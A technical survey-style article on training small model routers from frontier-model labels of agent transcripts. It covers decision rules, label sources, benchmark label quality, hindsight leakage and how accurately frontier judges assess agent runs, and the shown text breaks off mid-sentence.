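# Training small routers on frontier-model labels of agent transcripts: label quality, coverage and inherited errors

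## Learned routers and where their training labels come from

A model router decides which of several large language models should handle a task. Developers use routers because model prices differ far more than results do. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,746 tool-calling queries. GPT-5.4 answered 74.6% correctly, and the small GPT-5-nano answered 67.8% correctly at about one thirty-ninth of the cost. All eight models solved the same 27% of the queries and none solved another 14%, so the choice of model affected correctness only on the remaining 59%.

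A learned router is a small model trained on examples of good routing decisions, rather than a hand-written rule or a large model with a prompt. Such examples are scarce because a company's logs record which model did the work and what it produced, but not what a cheaper model would have done. Developers therefore often have a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) label past records, then train the small model on those labels. The small model can learn the frontier model's mistakes along with its good judgement.

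### Agents, transcripts and tiers

Much of this work now comes from agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads the task and calls a tool, such as a file search or a shell command. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the message history. The model then reads the longer history and acts again, and the loop continues until it submits an answer. The full record of the run is its transcript, which many papers call a "trajectory". The prefix is the part of the transcript that exists before a given step, and it is the only input a router has when it decides about that step.

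A router chooses from a pool of models, and a tier is a group of models in the pool with similar price and capability. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of eleven models in four tiers. It defines the right label for a step as the cheapest tier with at least one model that can handle the step correctly, given the step's prefix.

### Routing a request, a step or a run in trouble

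The simplest router reads the user's request once and assigns the whole job to one model, at the point when it has the least information about the job. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that two bug reports can read alike even though one needs a typo fixed and the other needs a rewrite across several modules. No amount of training on the reports alone will teach a router to tell them apart.

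Step-level routing chooses a model before every call. A cheap model may be enough to find a file even if writing the patch needs the top tier. *RSI-Router* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the possible savings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model alone solved 5% of the test tasks and a larger DeepSeek model alone solved 40%. A router that divided each task between the two solved 47% at 18% lower cost than DeepSeek alone. However, there were only 25 test tasks, and the system also gave the models written instructions for particular subtasks, so the results can't be attributed to routing alone. Step-level routing is also difficult because a poor choice at step 3 may not cause a problem until step 9, and trying every combination of choices is infeasible, since four tiers over twenty steps give about a trillion.

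Escalation starts every run on a cheap model and switches to a strong one if the run goes badly. In SWE-Router, the cheap model works for three turns, then a 7-billion-parameter model reads the partial transcript and estimates the chance that the cheap model will complete the task. If that chance is too low, the strong model starts again from the original task, because strong models tend to pick up mistakes from a weaker model's reasoning. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one, the router scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is equivalent to mixing the two models at random and 1 is equivalent to the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's price. The same router scored about 0.63 when it read only the task.

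NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing* describes a router that needs no training. From the third turn on, a language model judge reads a window of recent messages, and a confirmed verdict of trouble moves the conversation permanently to the strong model. If the judge times out or returns nonsense, the conversation stays on the cheap model. The judge can miss a loop that is longer than its window.

### The decision rule

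The same arithmetic applies to all of these designs. Let x be what the router can see, p_i(x) the chance that model i succeeds, c_i its cost in dollars, and λ the value placed on money. The router chooses the model with the highest

p_i(x) − λc_i

Son and colleagues state the rule for two models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies it to a larger pool of models, using small classifiers to estimate p_i from a model's internal activations before the model writes anything.

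λ is an exchange rate between dollars and probability. Suppose a cheap model succeeds 70% of the time at $0.10 and a strong one 80% of the time at $0.50. At λ = 0.2 per dollar the strong model scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and the cheap one 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the strong model wins. At λ = 0.3 the scores are 0.65 and 0.67, and the cheap one wins. The switch comes at λ = 0.25. The strong model charges 40 cents more for ten more points of success, which is $4 per extra success, and λ = 0.25 is the rate at which a success is worth exactly $4.

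*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) proves that a cost-adjusted rule of this kind is optimal for any pool of models, given the true probabilities. A router only has estimates. In the example at λ = 0.3, overrating the strong model by three points is enough to reverse the choice. Errors in the training labels matter most in close calls like this, which are common when models are similar.

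Costs also need to be measured, because list prices don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. In the Switchcraft pool, Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest list price but cost 23% more per query than GPT-5-nano because it used more tokens. Agarwal and colleagues also use a variant of the rule. Their router picks the cheapest model whose estimated chance of success meets a fixed threshold, and it can pick none if all of them seem likely to fail.

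### Why train a small router at all

Instead of training a router, a developer could ask a capable model before every step which model should handle it. The best public figures on what that costs come from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* (Tangedipalli and Singh, August 2026) reports a test of Switchyard, NVIDIA's open-source routing library. LangChain, which is an NVIDIA partner, ran the test itself.

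The test used 145 multi-step tasks, averaging 6.3 model calls each, in areas such as customer support and incident investigation. Every task started on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. A small judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, assessed each turn, and the task moved to Claude Opus 4.8 after two bad verdicts in a row.

| Models used | Cost per run of the suite | Cost per completed task | Accuracy |
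|---|---|---|---|
| Only Nemotron | $0.72 | $0.006 | 77.7% |
| Both, with the router | $3.00 | $0.026 | 80.0% |
| Only Opus | $11.45 | $0.092 | 86.0% |

Routing cut cost by 74% and accuracy by six points. Accuracy in individual runs varies by about 2.7 points, so the loss is probably real, but the 2.3-point gain over the cheap model is within that variation, as Tangedipalli and Singh say. Cost varied more, from $2.16 to $3.61 across five routed runs with identical settings, because the share of calls that went to Opus ranged from 4.1% to 9.1%.

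By the table's figures, a developer could have spent the same $3.00 sending a random 21% of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron, and expected to complete about 79.5% of them. The router's choices added only half a point to that. Switching from the routed setup to Opus on everything costs about 97 cents per extra completed task, so under the decision rule, anyone who values a completed task at more than a dollar should just use Opus. But the suite was too easy to show much about the router. Only eight points separate the two models on it, and a harder workload would leave more room for a router to help.

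The judge accounted for 21.2% of the routed spending and added roughly 700 milliseconds to each turn it assessed. Tangedipalli and Singh divide the judge's cost by the price gap between the two models to find the share of turns that must go to the cheap model for routing to break even. Here that was $0.64 divided by $10.73, or about 6%. If the two models have similar prices, the share can exceed 100%, in which case routing with that judge can't save money.

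A small trained router removes almost all of this overhead. Switchcraft's router has 67 million parameters and decides within 16.7 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an inexpensive graphics card. It costs at most $1.57 per million decisions, under 0.06% of the cost of the models it chooses. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) reports a median of 4.5 milliseconds per request for another small router on a faster card.

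A large model does not necessarily route well either. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as a router, it flagged only 7 of the 147 coding steps that needed the top tier. They used only one prompt template, and the model has since been superseded, but the result is a concern for anyone who plans to have a frontier model write the labels. Labelling is easier than live routing, though, because a labeller can take more time and read how the run ended.

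### Four sources of labels

The early learned routers handled single chat requests and differed largely in where their labels came from. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced Zooter, an 86-million-parameter router, in *Routing to the Expert*. They ran six 13-billion-parameter models on about 48,000 instructions, scored the responses with a reward model, which is trained to score responses roughly as people would, and trained Zooter to predict which model would score best. Because the scores were noisy, they blended each one with the average for instructions on the same topic. Zooter came first on 44% of 26 test subsets, against 31% for the best single model. Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid LLM*, used an automatic text-similarity score, the BART score, because it was cheaper than having GPT models rank the responses. Their router made up to 40% fewer calls to the large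 model with no drop in quality, although they measured quality with the same score they used for the labels. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, objected that reward models can pass on biases from their own training data, and used human votes instead, supplemented with judgements by GPT-4.

These methods have not carried over well to agents. When Li and colleagues tried them on Terminal-Bench with 2026 models, RouteLLM had exactly the same score and cost as using the large model for everything. Hybrid LLM solved 24.0% of the tasks for $8.62, while choosing between the two models by coin toss solved 26.7% for $8.22.

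Routing labels today come from human preferences, answer keys, execution or model judgements.

**Human preferences** are cheap to collect only when volunteers supply them. RouteLLM used 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous responses and pick the better one. The site had 64 models, and any given pair accounted for less than 0.1% of the comparisons, so Ong and colleagues grouped the models into ten tiers. Votes can cover any question a person might ask, but voters choose the response they like, which may not be the correct one. Few people are likely to vote on individual steps deep in an agent transcript, such as a long debugging session.

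**Answer keys** are a cheap source of labels where they already exist, since the only expense is running the models. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on 99,125 queries for about $2,300, or 2.3 cents a query. Coverage is narrow because someone must already have written down the right answer. Labels are typically wrong because a checker rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form. An existing checker for tool calls rejected 79,446 of 155,611 GPT-5.3-chat outputs that Switchcraft's corrected version accepted, often because a list came in a different order or the model had left out an optional default value. On one dataset, the old checker failed every answer, while the new one passed 53%.

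This error is systematic. It recurs on a recognisable kind of example, so a small model can learn it, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. A router trained on the old checker's labels would have learned that GPT-5.3-chat can't do a kind of task that it gets right about half the time.

**Execution** means running the alternative model and testing what it produces. Son and colleagues label a coding run by whether its patch passes the project's unit tests, and Yang and colleagues label single steps by rerunning tasks with cheaper models substituted. Of the four label sources, execution most directly tests what a router has to predict, but it is usually the most expensive because each label can require a whole new run. It also needs an environment that the developer can rebuild. Switchcraft could execute calls only for the part of its data that came with simulated environments,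 because the rest involved thousands of different tools, many of them private. The usual errors are tests that miss a fault and runs that pass or fail by luck.

**Model judgements** have the widest coverage, because a model can judge anything it can read, including old transcripts that nobody can rerun. They are also cheap, at about $700 for RouteLLM's 120,000 GPT-4 comparisons, or 0.6 cents each. They can be fairly accurate on simple questions. In *RouterWorld* (2026), a model that marked responses correct or incorrect agreed with the majority of six expert annotators on 92% of 150 responses. But it is harder to judge whether a cheaper model would have managed the same step, because that run never took place.

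A model judge's errors are also harder to see because developers often score the trained router against the same kind of judgement. Lau and Flores (2026), in *Teaching NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to route code reviews*, describe a typical case at CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. A stronger model wrote a reference routing decision for each code change. The team trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on about 10,000 of these decisions and then with reinforcement learning, all for under $100. On 1,000 held-out changes, the trained model chose the same route as the reference 80.7% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the GPT model the company had used before. The company calls this higher accuracy, but the test measured agreement with the reference decisions, not whether the reviews caught more bugs.

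## Turning an agent transcript into routing labels

To turn transcripts into routing labels, a developer usually collects runs, cuts each run into prefixes, asks the labeller a question about each prefix, converts the answer into a training target, filters out doubtful examples and stores the rest. *RIVO* (Li, Huang and Yu, 2026) describes every stage for a small model that decides whether a research agent should continue its current line of search or change direction. This model does not choose between language models, but a developer could produce router labels in much the same way.

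### From runs to stored examples

The RIVO team ran a 30-billion-parameter research agent on 3,229 questions and kept the 1,575 runs whose final answer GPT-4.1 marked correct. These runs contained 32,351 turns. For each turn, GPT-4.1 received the question, the correct answer and the transcript through that turn's result. It answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the evidence so far supported every essential part of the correct answer and, if not, whether the current direction had stopped being productive. The prompt included an instruction not to treat a single failed tool call as a reason to change direction.

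A fixed rule converted the answers into a target, which was "reroute" if the evidence was incomplete and the direction unproductive, and "continue" otherwise. After filtering, 29,252 examples from 1,475 questions remained, and they cost about $1,800, or six cents each. The team used 26,351 to train a 600-million-parameter student and 2,901 to test it, keeping all turns from the same question in the same set. If neighbouring turns of one run had been in both sets, the student could have scored well on the test just by recognising the run.

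Some developers check the frontier model's labels against existing ones. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), GPT-5 wrote training examples for a small router in an agent's memory system, and the developers kept only those in which GPT-5's decision matched a known label. Because the labels were already known, GPT-5 contributed only the written reasoning. This method works only where good labels already exist.

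Two details of RIVO would need to change for a model router. Its rule gives the label "continue" both to a promising search and to one that has already found everything it needs, so the student can't learn from these labels when to stop. RIVO uses a separate confidence threshold for that. Its prefixes also include the result of the turn being labeled, which suits a model that reviews finished turns. A router has to choose before the call, so its prefix must end one step earlier.

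### What to ask the labeller

To train a router, developers need labels that show whether a cheaper model would have sufficed for each step. They often ask the labeller an easier question instead, such as whether the run succeeded or whether the step was sound.

Success is the easiest label to establish, because tests or an answer key can often determine it. But there is only one verdict per run, and copying it to every step gives wasted steps the same label as decisive ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, using 462 runs of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They gave complete runs to JEV, a model that returns scores instead of text, and had it rate each action. When they asked whether the task would succeed after the action, actions that completed a subgoal scored 0.63 on average and actions that changed nothing scored 0.58.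 When they changed only the question, asking whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

Asking the labeller about individual steps gives finer labels. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) labels prefixes as healthy before the step where a run went wrong and as failing from that step onwards. It labels every prefix of a successful run as healthy. These labels suit an escalation router, which has to detect when a run is failing. They are much less useful for choosing a model before each step, because a sound step by a strong model may have been trivial or beyond every cheaper model in the pool, and an unsound step shows only that the model that took it failed once.

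To judge whether a cheaper model would have sufficed for a step, a developer needs to know how the cheaper models in the pool would have handled it. This is a counterfactual question, and the transcript gives direct evidence only about the model that took the step.

A labeller can still answer the question, but its answer is a prediction of how another model would behave. The labeller may have little information about that model, particularly if the model was released after the labeller's training cutoff. The prediction also has to cover later steps, because using a different model at step 3 would change the prefix for step 4.

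### Running the other models

Instead of guessing, one can run the missing models. The simplest way is to give every candidate the same history at each turn and have a judge score the responses, as *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) does for conversations. The number of calls grows only with the number of models times the number of turns. But because all candidates share one history, the labels don't reflect how a weak response would affect later turns.

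Paul and Nandy (2026) address part of this problem in *AgentRouter*. They took 6,250 agent runs, with about 50,000 steps in total, and executed every step on four tiers. They scored each output with an automatic metric and labelled the step with the cheapest tier that came within 2% of the top tier's score. The labelling assumed that earlier steps had gone to their own cheapest adequate tiers, so the context contained the kind of mixed-quality output that a deployed router would encounter. The metric still scores each step on its own, so a plausible output can pass even if it misleads the agent at a later step.

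### How TwinRouterBench tests a step

Yang and colleagues put the cheaper model into the run and check whether the whole task still succeeds. Their benchmark, TwinRouterBench (May 2026), has 970 labelled steps from 520 tasks across five existing benchmarks.

| Source | Tasks | Steps | Low | Mid | Mid-high | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing code) | 40 | 336 | 94 | 33 | 41 | 168 |
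| BFCL (calling functions) | 130 | 248 | 239 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| mtRAG (answering from documents) | 193 | 193 | 183 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| QMSum (summarising meetings) | 145 | 145 | 132 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| PinchBench (general agent tasks) | 12 | 48 | 41 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 520 | 970 | 689 | 62 | 49 | 170 |

The four columns on the right show how many steps were labelled with each tier. The lowest tier accounts for 71% of the labels, and all but two of the top-tier labels come from 40 code repairs. Of the 520 tasks, 439 have only one labelled model call, so the step-by-step search matters only for the other 81.

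Yang and colleagues start each label from a successful run by a strong model. For SWE-bench, they keep only runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 produced a patch that passed the official tests. Opus 4.6 then suggests, for each step, whether a cheaper tier might be enough and which tier to try first. They call this suggestion "a pruning device, never a label".

A program then works through the run from the first step to the last. At each step it does the following:

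1. It keeps the earlier steps at the tiers it has already settled on and leaves all later steps with the strong model.
2. It tries cheaper tiers for the current step, starting at the suggested tier and moving up in price, and runs the task to the end each time.
3. It accepts a tier if the task still passes in no more steps than the last accepted run took. The new run then replaces the old one.
4. If no cheaper tier passes, the step keeps the top tier.

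A run can pass even if the cheap model did its step badly, because the strong model may have repaired the damage later. Repairs usually take extra steps, so limiting the number of steps helps exclude these runs, but it would miss a repair that fits into an existing step.

For a 20-step run with four tiers, this greedy search needs at most 60 tier trials, three per step, because the top tier has already passed. Testing every combination would take 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, trials. Each tier trial can involve up to three models, so the worst case is 180 runs. The program saves some of that work by replaying earlier steps from stored responses.

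Each trial in the search includes all the downgrades accepted so far. This is useful, though the paper doesn't stress it, because it means the labels for a task have passed together in at least one real run. However, the search can miss the cheapest run overall. A better model at step 2 might let cheap models handle the next five steps, but the program never tries that if a cheap model got through step 2.

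In one of the code repairs, a 13-step fix to the SymPy mathematics library, the labels assigned four steps to the lowest tier, two to mid, four to mid-high and three to the top. Routing by these labels cut the cost from 9.5 cents to 5.8 cents. Step 9, the first to use the top tier, made up 3.7 of those 5.8 cents, compared with 1.0 cents in the original run, because the strong model had to process the whole history afresh instead of reusing its own cached work. The labels don't include this switching cost, so following them exactly is not always the cheapest way to run a task.

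### How reliable the TwinRouterBench labels are

Opus has more influence on the labels than the description of its role suggests. In the published pseudocode, a step that Opus marks as impossible to downgrade keeps its top-tier label without any trial, and the program never tries a tier below the one Opus suggests. (A table in the appendix describes a different search, which continues below the suggestion until a run fails.) Under the pseudocode, if Opus overestimates the tier a step needs, the label names a more expensive tier than necessary. Such errors are probably uncommon at the top tier, since Opus rarely chose that tier when Yang and colleagues had it route directly.

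The rule for passing a tier biases labels in the opposite direction, because a tier passes if any of its three models passes. Suppose each model handles a step 30% of the time. If their results are independent, at least one succeeds 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the time. The tier then usually counts as sufficient, even though the router's user gets only one of those models, which fails 70% of the time.

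Yang and colleagues adopted the rule because testing one model per tier seemed too strict. In a check of final steps in SWE-bench runs, three models together identified 28 of 33 steps that could go to a cheaper tier, while a single model identified only 15. On the other 13 of those 28 steps, the single model failed and another passed, so a developer who deployed only that model for the tier would be relying on 13 labels based on other models' passes. The public data give the tier but not the model that passed, so users can't correct for this. It matters less for the document and meeting tasks, where 315 of the 338 labels are based on passes by one model, DeepSeek V3.2.

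Those 338 labels have a different weakness. Yang and colleagues describe all their labels as execution-verified, but for documents and meetings a language model judges whether the output is good enough. They found that, under the original instructions, the judge passed answers that resembled the reference but were wrong or incomplete. Under their stricter instructions, the judge first checks whether the answer resolves the request. It fails any answer that contradicts the evidence, contains an important unsupported figure, or leaves it in doubt. The change is sensible, but about a third of the benchmark still depends on a model's judgment.

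The team also audited a random sample of 64 steps from the three sources with multi-step runs. A human reviewer read each prefix and judged whether the label could be one tier lower. The reviewer judged that 63 labels could not, and the team lowered the other one before release.

This is weaker support than 63 out of 64 sounds. By the proportions in the table, about 38 of the 64 labels would have been in the lowest tier already and couldn't go lower, so only about 26 could have failed the audit. The reviewer also judged by reading alone, which the runs were meant to replace. Most importantly, the audit did not check whether any label was too low. That is usually the worse mistake for a router's user because it can ruin the run, whereas a label that is too high wastes money on one step.

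The evidence on that side is limited and mixed. Yang and colleagues generated new responses for 15 steps using models from the labelled tiers, and reviewers found all 15 adequate, though nobody executed the proposed actions. They also reran five prefixes three times each and graded the outcomes. The top-tier coding prefix passed every time, but each of the four mid-tier prefixes failed once. Five prefixes are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a "sufficient" tier can fail fairly often. A router trained on the labels did well in live coding tests, which is better evidence that the labels are useful overall.

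### Hindsight leakage

Reading a whole transcript helps a labeller judge each step, because the transcript shows how the run ended. But it can also cause hindsight leakage, where a label depends on information that the router won't have when it decides. Suppose an agent opens a settings file at step 3, and a test fails at step 9 because of an odd value in that file. The labeller may mark step 3 as needing a top-tier model, even though it looked like any other file read at the time.

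Ordinary training on hindsight labels pushes the student towards P(y | x), the share of similar prefixes x that carry each label y. If 10% of such file reads turn out to matter, the best possible student estimates 10% for all of them, because it can't see what happens later. A router that picks the most likely label will never use the strong model there, but one that weighs probabilities against costs can still use the estimate. Hindsight labels therefore do little harm if they reflect how often trouble really follows, and more if the labeller has read the ending and blamed an unrelated step.

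Liu and colleagues measured how much seeing a run's ending changes a labeller's ratings. They had JEV rate 2,849 actions from 167 runs, first with only the prefix visible and then with more of the run. Showing the full run moved an action's rank within its run by 3.3 places on average, in runs of about 17 actions.

In one run, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. Given only the prefix, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. Given the full run, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. The full-run scores are clearly better, and full-run ratings also made better training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with JEV's full-run ratings of whether each action helped completed 82.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.3% with its prefix-only ratings.

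Hindsight worked here because the student could have reached the same conclusion without it. The task asks for a heated mug, so the need for a microwave is clear from the start. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) states the general condition that the student must be able to infer from its own inputs what the teacher worked out with extra information.

Koyluoglu's own results suggest how much accuracy is lost by falling short of this. The study trained a small model to advise another small model on writing database queries, using labels from runs of nine strategies on every training question. Rerunning each test question with the strategy that had worked best for it raised accuracy by 11.3 points, while following the trained adviser raised it by only 3.1. The adviser had no access to the structure of the database, which often determines which approach will work, and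 better labels could not have supplied that input.

RIVO has a related problem. GPT-4.1 saw the correct answer, though not later turns, and the student has to predict GPT-4.1's verdict without seeing that answer. For example, an agent researching the wrong company may seem to be making good progress to anyone who doesn't know which company is right.

Later information can also get into the student model's inputs and inflate test results. A common mistake is to cut runs at a fraction of their length, such as the halfway point. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses fixed turn numbers instead, because nobody knows the final length of a run that is still going. Each TwinRouterBench record lists the total number of steps next to the prefix, so anyone training on the data should remove that field. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026),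 a paper on predicting students' results from online course records, requires developers to cut the record before computing anything from it. An average computed over the full record would still contain later information even after the later entries were removed.

### Limiting what the labeller can use

One defence is to restrict what the labeller may write. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model to warn an agent when its next action is likely to cause trouble. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each training task and had a separate Sonnet 4.5 labeller compare failed runs with successful ones. The labeller writes a warning for the earliest step that sent the failed run off course and labels every other step "pass".

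The instructions require the warning to follow from what the agent could see at that step, without mentioning specific values, counts or answers that appear only later. If the two runs took essentially the same path and the failure was due to chance, the labeller must return no warning. When it looks for wasted effort in successful runs, it must not count an ordinary search as a mistake. For example, an agent can reasonably enter an empty room to look for an object if it couldn't have known the room was empty.

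The warnings from the first stage of training raised Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 54.6% to 71.4% on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, so many of the pitfalls must have been foreseeable. On a set of web-browsing tasks, they raised it only from 72.7% to 75.0%, little more than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues did not compare these results with results from an unrestricted labeller, so it is unknown how much the safeguards contributed. They acknowledge that noise and the labeller's biases may remain.

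Most of the safeguards for failed runs govern the wording of the warning, while the labeller still uses the ending to decide which step to blame. A routing label consists only of a step and a tier, so a rule against mentioning later facts would not change it. The instruction about searches is more relevant to routing because it requires that a better action was knowable at that step. A router version could require the labeller to cite something in the prefix that shows the step is hard.

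The other defence is to filter the labels afterwards, keeping only those based on signals visible at decision time. *ACM* (2026) does this for a model that decides when an agent should compress its history. It keeps a label only if the labeller's reasoning doesn't reveal the reference answer and cites cues the student can also see, such as repeated queries or circular searches. Koyluoglu instead has the labeller pick its advice from a fixed list of general instructions, none of which contains a name, date or value. Paul and Nandy restrict the student's inputs to five features available before the call, such as task type and context length. This keeps later information out of the inputs, but some labels may still be impossible to predict from them.

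A filter on stated reasons can miss cases where the labeller chooses a label because of the ending and then finds a plausible reason for it in the prefix. A more direct check would be to label each step twice, once from the prefix and once from the full transcript, as Liu and colleagues did with JEV's ratings. If the two labels agree, the ending probably made little difference. Steps where they disagree are still worth keeping, since the mug example shows that the label from the full transcript can be the better one. It makes most sense to spend money running the cheaper model on those steps.

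## How accurately frontier models judge agent transcripts

Researchers have mostly tested whether frontier models can tell if an agent's run succeeded. Fewer studies test whether they can find the step that went wrong, and hardly any test whether they can name the cheapest model that could have handled a step, which is the judgement a router's labels need. Frontier models are most accurate at judging success, less accurate at finding the faulty step, and least accurate at naming the cheapest adequate model, although this last result comes from one narrow test.

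### Precision, recall and kappa

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models could judge whether a recording of computer work fulfilled a written instruction. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, the most accurate judge, on the 528 hardest examples. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Instruction fulfilled | Instruction not fulfilled |
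|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 said success | 163 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 said failure | 64 | 271 |

Precision is the share of the judge's success verdicts that are right, here 163 of 193, or 84%. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, here 163 of 227, or 72%. The router learns to send a cheap model work it can't do when the judge wrongly accepts that model's runs, and to overspend on more expensive models when the judge wrongly rejects them.

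Precision also depends on what share of runs actually succeeded. GPT-5.5 accepted 10% of the bad recordings. With the same error rates on a batch where only one run in ten succeeded, its precision would be about 44%, so most of its success labels would be wrong. Cheap models may well succeed about that rarely on hard tasks.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two people guessing will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

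κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same number of success verdicts at random. GPT-5.5 was right on 434 of the 528 examples, so p_o is 0.82. It judged 36.6% of the recordings successful and 43.0% actually were, so p_e is 0.366 × 0.430 + 0.634 × 0.570, or 0.52. That gives a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

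### Whether the run succeeded

The bad examples in AgentHorizon are unusually convincing. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions, carried out both and recorded every screen. The instructions were then swapped, so that each recording shows the wrong task done competently. In one example, the instruction calls for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as asked. The median recording has 121 steps. Human reviewers dropped 327 of the 850 correctly paired recordings because they couldn't resolve their doubts about them.

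On the hardest examples, GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good recordings and on bad ones) of 80.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0%. Opus was more likely to accept bad recordings, and accepted 25% of them. On the 683 easier examples, the three models scored between 86% and 95%, and Opus did best. The team chose the hard examples because three other models often got them wrong, which partly explains the low scores.

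These recordings show people at work, but the earlier *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on real agent failures. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four web agents, and when two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 judges, at 69.8%, with 83.1% recall. The hand-written checks that came with the tasks had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, because they often rejected correct answers over unimportant differences in wording.

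Those judges are now old, and newer ones seem too cautious about calling a run successful. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus assessed web-agent runs with 77–89% precision but only 35–65% recall. A run counted as a success if the judge gave it a probability of success above 0.5. Despite their low recall, the judges ranked the runs well. Opus gave a successful run a higher probability than a failed one about 93% of the time. Much of the low recall therefore comes from the threshold, which a developer with some trusted labels could lower. The input may also have made the judges cautious, since they read web pages as text, cut off at 12,000 characters, without screenshots.

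Judges do much better on narrow questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked Claude Opus 4.8's runs on 50 tasks against written rubrics and agreed with human graders on 96% of 941 decisions. Its kappa was about 0.90, compared with 0.63 on the hard recordings. Some of that gap comes from the choice of hard examples, but deciding whether an agent met one stated requirement is also easier than judging a whole run.

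In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on financial modelling, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the agents' work. Old logs rarely come with a rubric, so a labeller would usually have to write its own.

### Which step went wrong

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the faulty step as the earliest one where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours looking for this step in 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers and settled those by discussion. They judged from the logs whether a correct action would have changed the outcome, and did not rerun the corrected step to check.

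GPT-4o identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of runs and the faulty step in 14.2%, using the best method for each. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent. Going through the log one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake worked best for finding the step, but used five times as many tokens. Some methods did worse than random guessing. In runs of at most ten steps, GPT-4o found the faulty step 13% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with 19% for a random guess.

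*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the harder task of listing every error in a run with its type and location. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research questions and 5% on code repairs for getting both type and location right. For location alone, it scored 55% and 24%. The models' misses were also systematic, since nearly all of them scored zero at recognising cases where the agent had mishandled earlier context or instructions.

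Current models are better at finding the faulty step but still miss it about half the time. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45% of failed runs, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% across repeated evaluations. The best method that used only the structure of the run scored 21%. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 ones.

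Part of the shortfall may come from the reference labels, because people disagree about faults too. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently picked the earliest point in each failed run where someone could usefully intervene. All three chose the same point in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. By those figures, two annotators picked at random would agree about 81% of the time. A model that matches the reference half the time falls well short of that, even allowing for the different data. Because the choice of faulty step can depend on the annotator's perspective, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores a ranked list of suspect steps.

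Naming the type of failure can be easier than locating it. The usual starting point is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The annotators in *Repair or Resample?* used four categories based on MAST and reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.62 on the main cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared an automatic labeller with settled human labels, using a 0-to-1 score that combines precision and recall. The labeller scored 0.91 for broad failure types and 0.84 for detailed ones. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judges with identical inputs disagreed about detailed causes, but they saw only the final response and the correct answer.

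On the longer runs, GPT-4o came within five steps of the fault 43% of the time when it read the whole log, but it identified the exact step only 4% of the time. How much these near misses matter depends on the router. If a developer trains an escalation router on prefixes marked healthy or failing, placing the fault three steps late mislabels three prefixes. For a step-level router, an error of even one step assigns the strong model to the wrong step.

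### Which model would have been enough

The most direct evidence on this judgement comes from a side experiment in TwinRouterBench, in which Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to pick a tier for each step. The prompt described the eleven models in the pool and gave their SWE-bench solve rates. On the code repairs, 36 of the 336 answers were malformed, leaving 300.

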